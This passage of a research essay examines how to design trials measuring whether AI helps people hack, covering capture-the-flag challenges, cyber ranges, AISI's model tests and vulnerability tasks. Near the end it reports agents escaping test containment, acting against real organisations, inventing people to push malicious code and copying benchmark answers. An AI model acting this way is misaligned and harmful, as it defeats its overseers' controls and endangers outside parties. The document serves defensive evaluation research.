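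Reproducing an exploit can also give the wrong result. If an exploit works only one time in ten, a researcher who runs it once will reject it 90% of the time. An exploit may also succeed only because the copy of the target system is weaker than the original. AISI turned off some Windows protections on Zero Energy, including one that guards stored credentials, because they ran badly on its virtual machines. And a working exploit doesn't show who wrote it. A participant may have downloaded it, which is misleading only if the trial measures what people understand rather than what they can achieve.

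Professional testers usually deliver a written report, and an expert then has to decide whether each finding is real and how much it matters. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study of AI-assisted testing across nine government organisations, lists 407 findings. Some were critical weaknesses that could have let outsiders run their own code. The organisations already knew about some of the others and had contained them with other controls, so the total doesn't measure how many ways an attacker could get in. Experts also disagree, as the two graders in the reverse-engineering trial sometimes did even though they knew the programs well. Language models make grading harder because they can describe a nonexistent flaw as convincingly as a real one. Graders should not know which arm a report came from, though its style may reveal this.

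### From a verified break-in to real harm

One objection to this argument is that verifying that a test system was compromised is easier than showing that the result predicts anything about real targets. A network with no staff is a proxy for a defended company, much as a harmless virus is a proxy for a dangerous one, and the cyber proxy may be just as hard to validate.

Zero Energy, for example, had automated protection software but no security team to investigate or respond to alerts. It also had no real users and no cloud services, although most organisations now depend on the cloud. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of CTF challenges, and described ranges with defensive tools as an improvement. Nearly two years later, AISI's hardest range had those tools but still lacked a security team. The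 UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The Zero Energy result alone doesn't establish this, though it may well be right. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Breaking in is often only the start of an attack. An intruder may have to stay unnoticed, keep access after the victim changes passwords, and find something worth stealing or disrupting. Capturing a flag doesn't measure these later steps, and including them could reverse a trial's result. Suppose that 18% of people break in without AI and 30% with it, an uplift of 12 percentage points. If defenders stopped 90% of the unassisted intruders before they did any damage, 1.8% of the people without AI would succeed. If intruders with AI were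 clumsier and defenders stopped 95% of them, only 1.5% of the people with AI would succeed, so AI would have led to more break-ins but fewer damaging attacks.

Attackers who use AI clumsily can still succeed. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an unskilled attacker who breached 14 companies with AI agents while leaving obvious holes in the work. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, says that relying on AI has led attackers to make many mistakes, with little evidence of greater sophistication.

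Even so, the objection goes too far in treating the two fields as equal. In biology, estimating actual harm from a trial result depends almost entirely on opinion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When asked to suppose that 25% of participants in a repeat of the laboratory trial succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. Nobody can run an experiment to test whether that increase is right.

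Hacking researchers can test more of the steps between a participant's task and real harm. They can put defenders on the network and record whether they notice the intruder, change the passwords after a week and see who still has access, or plant false customer records and check whether anyone copies them out. Biology researchers can't start an epidemic to test whether a pathogen would spread. Real cyberattacks are also frequent enough to provide some check on predictions from trials, whereas large deliberate outbreaks are too rare. Martin reported in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This check is rough because many victims don't report attacks and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

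Hacking trials therefore have the largest advantage over biological ones in testing whether someone can break into a particular system. They keep that advantage for stealth and lasting access if researchers pay for the staff and time to test them, but mostly lose it for the damage that follows. The same stolen password may disrupt one company for an afternoon and close a hospital for a week, depending on backups, the attacker's aims and how quickly staff react. Hacking researchers, like those in biology, have to rely on forecasts of that damage.

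## Capture-the-flag challenges as trial tasks

Many CTF challenges start as real vulnerabilities. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers who find a flaw in working software rebuild it in a small, isolated system so that others can learn to exploit it. The challenge's author hides a flag where only a successful attack should reach it, then solves the challenge to confirm that the attack works. Players get a short description and either files to analyse or a running copy to attack.

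Most competitions use the Jeopardy format, in which teams choose from a board of separate challenges and earn more points for harder ones. Researchers can run a trial in this format with existing software, such as the open-source system CTFd. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) identified the platform behind 119 online competitions from the first eight months of 2025, and 45 of them used CTFd.

There are five usual categories:

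- **Web:** attack a website, for example through a form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database.
- **Cryptography:** recover a secret from encryption that someone designed or used badly.
- **Reverse engineering:** work out what a compiled program does.
- **Forensics:** find evidence in a disk image, a damaged file or recorded network traffic.
- **Binary exploitation, or "pwn":** take control of a compiled program by giving it input that corrupts its memory.

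Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges cover only part of a real intrusion. Players usually have no defenders to evade and can stop once they find the flag. They also don't have to search many systems for one they can break into, as real attackers often do. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) argues that CTF challenges suit language models especially well, while professional security assessments still need experienced people to guide the models. If so, a trial built on CTF challenges may overstate uplift in professional work.

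### Choosing a difficulty that can reveal uplift

Even if AI triples a person's odds of solving any challenge (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the measured uplift depends heavily on the challenge's difficulty. The last column shows how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of a significant result.

| Challenge | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | People needed in each arm |
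|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 3 points | about 470 |
| Medium | 40% | 67% | 27 points | about 50 |
| Hard | 1% | 3% | 2 points | about 800 |

A trial with 50 people in each arm would probably detect the uplift on the medium challenge but miss it on the easy and hard ones. Nearly everyone solves the easy challenge anyway (a ceiling effect), and nearly everyone fails the hard one (a floor effect). RAND's harder attack chains also had a floor effect.

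If AI triples the odds of solving a challenge, the difference in solve rates is largest when 37% of people solve it without AI and 63% solve it with AI. Designers don't know the size of the benefit in advance, so they do better to include challenges of several difficulties around that level than to rely on one. A challenge is too hard to reveal uplift only if nobody in either arm can solve it. If nobody solves it without AI but 60% solve it with AI, the trial has clear evidence of uplift.

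### Estimating difficulty before the trial

A trial designer can estimate a challenge's difficulty from the share of people who solved it in a past competition, but that share also depends on who entered. A challenge that 10% of schoolchildren solve may be trivial for professionals. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), which is about a physics test, describes a statistical method that estimates a question's difficulty separately from the ability of the people answering it. In the simplest version, the logarithm of a person's odds of success equals their ability minus the task's difficulty. If beginners and experts have attempted some of the same challenges, the designer can put both groups on one scale and predict how a new group would do.

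Solve times also help indicate how difficult a challenge is. *Cybench* (2024), a set of challenges for testing AI, orders its tasks by how long the first team took to solve them, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. For one of the competitions, the researchers had to count from the start of the event, so a challenge that every team left until last would look harder than it was. Hack The Box instead uses the median participant's time from opening a challenge to submitting the flag, according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). This time can still include breaks for meals and sleep.

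Solve rates and solve times can give very different estimates of a challenge's difficulty. In *AIRTBench* (2025), which uses challenges about attacking AI systems, 82% of people solved a challenge called bear4, which suggests that it was easy. But they took 41.6 hours on average, which suggests that it was very hard. People probably spent much of that time doing something else, and the models that solved the challenge took about a minute.

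Recent competition results can also overstate how many people would solve a challenge without AI, because many players now use it. Suppose that 10% of people solve a challenge without AI and 60% with it. If half the entrants use AI, the recorded solve rate will be 35%. A trial designer who expects the same rate in the control arm will get 10%, which is much closer to the floor.

A supervised pilot without AI avoids this, though a small one gives only a rough estimate. If 5 of 12 people solve a challenge, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. A pilot can also expose faulty tasks. In *Cry Wolf* (2020), an experiment in which people judged security alerts, weaker participants did better than stronger ones on at least one alert, a sign that the alert was misleading. If weaker hackers do better on a CTF challenge, the designer should look for a misleading description or a guessable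 answer.

### Tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI

A pilot without AI shows how hard a challenge is for people, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Macaulay and colleagues give the example of challenges built around very large applications, which exhaust people but which a model can read much faster. Removing the names from a compiled program also makes the work more tedious for people but has little effect on models. Conversely, a model whose tools only accept typed commands can fail at something people find easy, such as using a program with a graphical interface.

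The category of a challenge doesn't reliably predict whether agents or people will do better. At the William & Mary competition, Tang and colleagues found that agents did worse than human teams in reverse engineering. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that an agent did better than comparable people in reverse engineering and worse on web challenges. The two studies used different models, tools and challenges, any of which could explain the conflicting results.

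Designers therefore have to test the model they will use on the challenges they will use, and more than once. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) found that repeated runs of its AI system under identical conditions produced different outcomes on 5 of 15 challenges. Test runs can identify challenges that the model always solves alone. On those challenges, the AI arm's result will mostly depend on whether participants give the model the whole problem.

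### Published solutions

After a competition, players publish write-ups of their solutions. A model may have learned these in training, and participants in the control arm may find them with a search engine, so write-ups can bias the measured uplift in either direction. Suppose 30% of people would solve a new challenge without AI and 50% with it, an uplift of 20 points. If half of those who would have failed in each arm find a write-up and use it to solve the challenge, the rates rise to 65% and 75%, and the uplift falls to 10 points. But if the model has memorised the solution and the control arm can't find it, the measured uplift will be higher than the uplift on unfamiliar problems.

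Lee and colleagues tested AI agents on 180 retired challenges and on new challenges in five live competitions. The success rate was 14.4% on the retired challenges and 6.3% on the new ones. This gap is weak evidence of memorisation because the new challenges may have been harder. The evidence of copying is much stronger. When the researchers gave one agent web search, its success rate on the retired challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Its logs contained 63 cases of copying a flag from an outside source and eight of using a write-up. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the answer from it.

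Changing the flag stops this kind of copying, but participants can still follow the published method. New challenges avoid both problems until someone leaks them, but they take much longer to prepare and nobody knows how difficult they are. They can also become too easy before anyone uses them. Debono (2026) complains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, a post for the security company OtterSec, that an author can spend months on a challenge only for a model released the day before the competition to solve it at the first attempt.

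*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) includes standardised task libraries among the emerging solutions to problems with uplift studies. A shared library would make trials easier to compare, but a single leak could spoil the tasks for every later trial. New challenges are worth the extra effort for a trial meant to measure how people cope with unfamiliar problems. Retired challenges are good enough for training participants and rehearsing the procedure.

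Participants in the control arm can still use AI even when the challenges are new. At a national final, the UK's organisers gave competitors locked-down laptops with copy and paste disabled. Macaulay and colleagues report that one competitor still reached an AI feature through a search interface, which the organisers caught by inspecting network traffic. A trial that lets its control arm search the web has to block such features or count them as part of the comparison.

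Keeping AI out is even harder when people take part from home. According to sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026*, the online competition RITSEC banned using AI to solve challenges autonomously. The organisers later disqualified about a hundred teams. They checked write-ups, interviewed the top teams and looked for invented flags, which models produce but people almost never do. Researchers could use the same checks on a control arm.

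### Giving each person two challenges

In a crossover design, each person attempts one challenge with AI and a similar one without it, serving as their own comparison. If people's two scores correlate at 0.5, a crossover needs about a quarter as many people as a trial with separate arms. Getting a result from each person in both conditions halves the number needed, and reducing the effect of differences between people halves it again.

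Practice or an easier challenge can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Randomising both the order of the conditions and the challenge used in each prevents this. Suppose that in a first session without AI, 40% of people solve challenge A and 20% solve challenge B. Suppose also that AI adds 15 percentage points and that practice adds 10 in the second session. Researchers randomly divide participants into four equal groups, one for each combination of condition order and challenge order.

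| Group | First session | Second session | Result with AI minus result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A without AI: 40% | B with AI: 45% | 5 points |
| 2 | A with AI: 55% | B without AI: 30% | 25 points |
| 3 | B without AI: 20% | A with AI: 65% | 45 points |
| 4 | B with AI: 35% | A without AI: 50% | −15 points |

The average of the four groups is 15 points, exactly what AI adds, although no single group gives that result. If everyone used AI second, as in Meta's trial, only groups 1 and 3 would exist, and their average would be 25 points because it would include the benefit of practice. If everyone attempted B with AI and A without it, only groups 1 and 4 would exist, and their average would be −5 points. AI would appear to do harm because B is harder.

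Randomisation doesn't remove every effect of order. If people who use AI first learn something that adds 6 points to their later result without it, groups 2 and 4 each show 6 points less uplift, and the average falls from 15 points to 12. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, where 45% succeed with AI and 30% without. This recovers the 15 points, but it uses half the data and loses the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

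The two challenges should require similar skills and be about equally difficult, both for people and for the model. They should not share a trick, or solving one will reveal how to solve the other. Such pairs are easier to arrange with one-hour challenges than with attack chains that take a whole day.

### Competitions in 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in picoCTF, a student competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic's *cyber competitions* reports that Claude solved 32 of the 41 challenges and placed 297th of 10,460 teams. A year later, each of the top 50 teams solved every challenge. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) found in *Skill or Shortcut?* that the median time to the first solve of a hard challenge had dropped from about 40 minutes to 5.

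Kearns and colleagues could not observe who used AI, but they consider AI use the most plausible cause. They argue that the challenges were no easier than before, and that leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, whereas the 2026 solves came as soon as the competition opened. Their argument is persuasive, though they had no fixed set of challenges to compare across years. Only the top teams reached the ceiling. Across all teams, the solve rate on hard challenges roughly tripled but was still only about 18%, so the same challenges could reveal uplift among ordinary students.

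Hack The Box's annual competition changed in a similar way. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that two teams completed every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents. The challenges and entrants also changed, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

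The best human competitors were still ahead in some recent contests. At NeuroGrid in November 2025, a human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI entrant placed 18th in the general division of Codegate, a competition in Seoul, in July 2026. Neither result sets an upper limit on what AI can do, because a different model or a larger budget might have produced a better result. An AI system won a student competition in Florida in November 2025, with 215 points to the best human team's 205.

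Macaulay and colleagues give the most detailed account of which challenges models still could not solve in mid-2026. The unsolved cryptography challenges involved advanced or unfamiliar mathematics. Those in web security included flaws specific to one application and flaws that depend on the precise timing of events. At the DiceCTF qualifiers, models solved every binary exploitation challenge except one, an attack on the Linux kernel.

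At another competition, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes that the AI tools couldn't process, a video game on a physical console, and persuading the organisers in person. People had an advantage over models on these challenges mainly because the models couldn't access or process the material. Only the persuasion challenge resembles a common part of real attacks. Macaulay and colleagues expect challenges designed to resist AI to remain effective for a season or two, until write-ups enter the training data.

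### What saturation means for trials

Sperisen and colleagues concluded from RAND's retest with agents that CTF challenges may be approaching saturation, the point at which models solve nearly all of them. Many of the purely technical challenges that models still can't solve are also too hard for nearly everyone else, so both arms of a trial with novices would score near zero on them. On most other challenges, people who let a capable agent do the work will score near the maximum.

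When everyone with AI solves a challenge, a trial can still find a large uplift, but its size mostly reflects the choice of challenge. The uplift is 10 percentage points if 90% of people solve the challenge without AI, and 95 points if 5% do. The trial shows that AI makes the task easy, which may be worth knowing, but it can't show whether next year's model helps more.

Debono blames the scoring, because a Jeopardy challenge is either solved or not, so all the strong teams end up with the same score. He would rather score teams on how well they do against each other, as some competitions already do. In attack-defence contests, each team protects its own copy of a vulnerable service while attacking everyone else's. In king-of-the-hill contests, teams submit programs or strategies that compete repeatedly. Debono's experiment was a shooting game in which teams worked out how the software communicated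 and then wrote bots to beat the other players. He thought the scores reflected each team's effort well, but he didn't know how to apply the idea to web, cryptography or binary exploitation challenges.

Relative scores would also complicate an uplift trial. If participants with AI compete against participants without it, each point AI helps one side win may be a point the other side loses, so the gap between the arms will exaggerate AI's benefit. Researchers could avoid this by having every participant face the same fixed set of opponents.

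## Cyber ranges and emulated company networks

Researchers who need a harder and more realistic task than a CTF challenge can use a cyber range, an isolated network of machines built to resemble an organisation's systems. They usually build it from virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run side by side on larger servers. They can then copy the whole network, let someone attack the copy and delete it afterwards.

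### The parts of a range

Participants work from an attacker machine, often running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools. From there they can reach some of the target hosts, such as web servers, file stores and staff computers. Designers usually divide the hosts into several networks, so that someone who takes over a public website can't directly reach the payroll system.

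Each host has user accounts with different permissions. Many companies manage these accounts through Active Directory, Microsoft's central directory of users and permissions. An attacker who becomes its administrator controls nearly every Windows machine that depends on it. AISI's Zero Energy range has three directories, for the corporate offices, IT management and research. Zorz reports that attackers start on a Kali machine with network access but no account in any directory, and have to take over the research directory.

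In a real company, staff constantly open emails, visit websites and save files. Scripts can imitate this activity on a range. Without it, an attacker can't intercept passwords sent over the network or trick someone into opening an attachment, so whole types of attack are impossible.

Designers usually plant weaknesses too, such as a reused password or an outdated program, that together form a route to the goal. AISI planted a route in The Last Ones, one of its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. A planted route ensures the task is possible, but it makes the range easier than a network whose owners have tried to close every route. Without a planted route, researchers may not know whether people failed because they lacked skill or because there was no way in.

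Finally, a range needs logs of activity on each machine and on the network between them, and a way to reset everything. Before each new session, researchers restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of every machine's state.

### What a range tests that a single challenge does not

On a range, participants have to move between machines and keep track of what they find over many hours. A password found on the second machine may also work on the ninth, but participants have to record it and think to try it there. AI could help them by keeping good notes, or hinder them by repeating an early wrong guess about how the network is laid out.

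Small improvements also add up over a long attack. If someone has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't continue after failing one, they have a 19% chance of finishing. If AI raises the chance at each step to 98%, the chance of finishing rises to 52%. A trial would need several hundred people in each arm to detect the 3-point uplift on one step, but only a little over 30 in each arm to detect the 33-point uplift on the whole attack.

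But long attacks can also hide uplift. If people have an 80% chance of completing each step without AI and an 85% chance with it, fewer than 1% in either arm will finish an attack of 29 or more steps, so researchers have to score individual steps to find any difference.

### Running a human trial on a range

Each participant needs a private copy of the range, made from the same snapshot. On a shared network, one participant could change a password and lock out everyone else, or leave behind a tool that makes the next participant's task easier.

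Researchers should check each copy before its session starts. A script can confirm that every machine is running, that the accounts work and that the planted weaknesses are still there. It also helps to run the known solution from start to finish on a spare copy, then delete that copy because the attack will have changed it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests of AI agents in July 2026 in which an error in the instructions sometimes led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI has since added checks that the intended route works. Researchers should also test the routes they meant to close. Doing so might have revealed the misconfigured router on Zero Energy.

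All participants start from the same position, with the same tools, account and written goal. The starting position determines what the trial measures. For example, if participants start with control of an employee's computer, the trial measures what they can do after a break-in, but not whether they could have broken in.

During the session, the researchers record each participant's screen, commands and conversations with the AI. The clocks on all the machines must be synchronized. Otherwise it may be impossible to tell whether a participant ran a command before or after the AI suggested it.

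Before the trial, the researchers should also write a rule for how to count runs stopped by outages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy. The model solved the other 11, so its success rate is 100% if the stopped run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure.

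Leaving every interrupted session out of a human trial can create a false uplift. For example, if 20 of 50 people succeed in each arm, AI makes no difference. But if people with AI scan the network more aggressively and crash it in 10 sessions that would have failed anyway, leaving those sessions out raises the AI arm's success rate from 40% to 50%. Under a fairer rule, a crash that a participant causes counts as part of their attempt. If the platform fails by itself, the researchers stop the clock, restore a recent snapshot and give back the lost time. The person who decides what caused a crash should not know which arm the participant is in.

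### AISI's tests of models

AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. AISI tested AI models on both ranges without human participants. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026. AISI published later results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026 and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. The table also includes the Zero Energy results from December, which Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The token limits cap how much text a model can process in one attempt.

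| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o | 1.7 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens, 16 with up to 100 million |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
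| Cooling Tower | Best models up to February 2026 | 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, 3 at most |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Did not finish |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Did not finish |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished all 12 runs |

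The improvement over two years is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. If two models were equally good at The Last Ones, results at least as far apart as 3 and 6 out of 10 would occur more than a third of the time. The table therefore can't show that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 on that range.

Counting steps can also make a model seem closer to finishing than it is. The best run among the first seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%.

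Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the person running the model. A human trial that restricts how long people can use an AI may therefore underestimate what a patient novice could do with it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve Zero Energy, at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In an eight-hour session like RAND's, at least half of the runs by either model would have counted as failures. If trial participants can use such agents, researchers should let the agents run overnight or state that they are measuring what people can achieve in one day.

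A human trial on these ranges could compare people without AI, people with AI, and AI working alone. The AI-only group would show how much people contribute. If people without AI completed 8 steps on average, people with AI 24, and the AI alone 22, the uplift from AI would be 16 steps, but people would add only 2 steps to the AI's own average.

A control arm would also replace estimates of human speed with measurements. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, and later raised the estimate to 20. If the later figure is right, a fair trial would need at least three working days per person.

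### Human attackers on ranges

Researchers have already run multi-day experiments with human attackers, though not to study AI assistance. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the ReSCIND programme to find out whether defenders could exploit attackers' cognitive biases. In GAMBiT, a ReSCIND project, security professionals spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. They started from a Kali Linux machine and received a dossier of objectives.

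Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, analysed 33 of these professionals. They took alerts from Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic for signs of attack, and had a language model sort them by technique. They identified 1,964 uses of a technique, 71% of which were reconnaissance. Only 13 people showed signs of moving between machines, and only three showed signs of taking data out.

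An uplift trial on a similar range could therefore have a floor effect even if its participants were professionals with two full days to work. But alerts are an imperfect record of progress, because a noisy scan can trigger many and a careful theft may trigger none. More people may have reached the later stages than the alerts indicate.

Kim and colleagues conclude that scores on tests of reasoning and attitudes to risk predicted which techniques people used, while expertise did not. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the counts varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model assumed. The model's margins of error are therefore probably only about half as wide as they should be. If they were widened to match, none of the 12 significant links between a particular score and a particular technique would remain significant. Uplift trials that count commands or alerts could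 easily have the same problem, because one person's activity often comes in bursts.

Kim and colleagues also excluded 31 people, nearly half the total, from the two experiments because their data were incomplete. In an uplift trial, losing so many people could undo the benefit of randomisation, particularly if one arm lost more than the other.

A smaller ReSCIND project, ASCEND, recorded its participants in far more detail. Five experts each attempted two short CTF tasks while thinking aloud. According to IARPA's *Cognitive Task Analysis Study Cover Sheet*, the researchers recorded the following:

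- **On the attacker's machine:** screen video, every terminal command and its output, key presses, mouse movements, copied text, browser activity and the programs started.
- **On the targets:** system events, successful and failed logins, and the web pages and flags that each server sent out.
- **On the network:** full copies of the traffic, which the researchers left unencrypted where possible so that they could read it.

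Most of this would be useful in an uplift trial. For example, the record of copied text could show whether a participant pasted a command from the AI or typed their own. However, the unencrypted traffic made the targets less realistic and would help any participant trying to intercept passwords.

### Realism, cost and live networks

According to Constantin, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Human trials on such a range would cost much more to run than tests of models. 100 professionals working 20 hours each at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $200,000, compared with $16,800 for 100 typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

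Even an expensive range like Zero Energy lacks real users and the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in real companies. Those systems give attackers more ways in but also more to search through, so their absence could make a range harder or easier.

A range is easier to attack when it has no defenders. AISI notes that models faced no penalty on its earlier ranges for actions that would trigger security alerts. Researchers could hire a blue team, but it is much cheaper to record the alerts and report how many successful participants triggered them.

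The alternative is a real company or university network, as in a Stanford study that compared professional testers with AI agents. A live network has real users, clutter and defenders, but researchers can't reset it between participants, so if staff fix a flaw during the trial, later participants face a harder task. The owner must also give permission, set limits on what participants may touch, and have someone ready to stop an attack that threatens a working system. These safeguards may be enough for experienced professionals, but novices could do damage without realising it.

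A staging system, the copy of a live system that an organisation uses to test changes, is a good compromise. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its research platform and found several real ones. Researchers could remove any real data and passwords from such a system and then make a copy for each participant.

### Keeping agents inside the range

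People who attack a range by hand can usually follow an instruction to leave everything outside it alone. Agents need stronger limits, as AISI discovered in July 2026. It had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

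In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to support the change. A maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

The 10 runs don't give a reliable rate for this behaviour because they were not independent. One agent left accounts and files online, and later agents found and used them. In a human trial, one participant's agent could likewise leave material online that helps later participants, even if each participant had a private copy of the range.

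OpenAI had a different problem that month. It had meant to isolate its test environment, but the models found a way onto the internet, according to Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026). They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a likely source of information about their test, which led to the breach of that company.

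Researchers should therefore build the range to contain an agent that tries to leave. The range should block all outside connections except those the trial needs. Participants can search the web on a separate computer that the agent can't control, and researchers can store common tools inside the range. Many agents need a connection to the company that runs the model. If that company's service includes web search, the agent may be able to use it to reach the internet, so researchers should switch the search off or monitor it.

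Participants can't be the main safeguard against an agent acting outside the range, because it may run commands faster than they can read them, and a novice may not recognise a real company's address. The risk grows with the size of the trial. If an agent acted outside the range in 1% of sessions, a trial with 80 people using agents for one session each would have about a 55% chance of at least one incident.

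The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them credentials that expire quickly, and testing the emergency shutdown. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI announced it could resume most testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring, and reviewing how it designs its tests.

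Strict containment makes a trial less realistic, because a criminal's agent would have access to the whole internet. If that access helps agents more than it helps people working by hand, the trial will underestimate uplift. Researchers can reduce this problem by running a pilot to see which tools and websites agents try to use, then providing safe copies of them.

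## Known and novel vulnerabilities as trial tasks

A trial can ask participants to attack a known vulnerability, which has been published and usually patched, or a novel one, which nobody has yet reported to the software's maker. This choice affects which attackers the results apply to, because attackers' skills affect whether they rely on known or novel vulnerabilities.

### The life of a vulnerability

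Suppose a file-sharing program installed by thousands of companies has a flaw that nobody notices for three years. An attacker who wants to use the flaw during that time has to find it and then build an exploit. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that finding a zero-day can take months of expert research, and that barriers like this have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

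An attacker who finds the flaw may keep it secret and use or sell it, while a security researcher would normally report it privately to the maker. Until the maker releases a patch, only people who found the flaw, or heard about it from someone who did, can exploit it.

The patch protects everyone who installs it but also helps attackers. A skilled attacker can compare the program before and after the patch, work out what the mistake was, and attack machines that don't have the patch yet. Once somebody publishes a working exploit, much less skilled attackers can use it against machines that are hard to update, such as medical devices and industrial equipment.

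Building an exploit from a patch has often taken weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites WannaCry, which struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw for which a public exploit appeared after about two weeks. If AI shortens this delay, more machines will still be unpatched when attacks begin, even if AI never finds a new flaw.

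### Known vulnerabilities

When a trial task uses a known flaw, researchers already know that it exists and what causes it. They usually have a fixed version of the program, so they can check that an exploit works on the vulnerable version and fails on the fixed one.

*CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, requires an AI agent to crash the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. An agent can still pass this check by triggering the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of the tasks, such as a description that pointed to a different flaw. When they required the model GLM-5.3 to trigger the intended flaw, its score fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. A language model made many of these judgements, so the corrected score is an estimate.

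The gap was larger in *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which gave models an input that triggers a known flaw and asked them to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a flag. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. In a human trial, captures like the other 90 should count if the trial measures whether people can break in, but not if it measures whether they can exploit a particular flaw. Before the trial starts, researchers should decide which of these to measure.

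A bigger problem for uplift trials is that participants in the control arm may find a working exploit online, just as they may find write-ups of CTF challenges. The measured uplift from the same AI can therefore be large on the day a vulnerability is patched but small a month later, once anyone can download an exploit.

Researchers who want to measure uplift on patch day can limit both arms to what was available that day. Xiao and colleagues set a similar limit when they tested models on 21 Windows flaws. The models received the program before and after the patch, Microsoft's short public notice and the output of standard analysis tools, but had no internet access. To measure uplift against machines that stay unpatched for months, researchers should let both arms search for public exploits, as real attackers would.

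A model may have learned how to exploit a flaw that became public before its training data ended. Real attackers of old, unpatched machines would have the same advantage, so a trial about such attacks can include older flaws. A trial about new patches needs flaws published after the training data ended, because a model can't have memorised a newly released patch.

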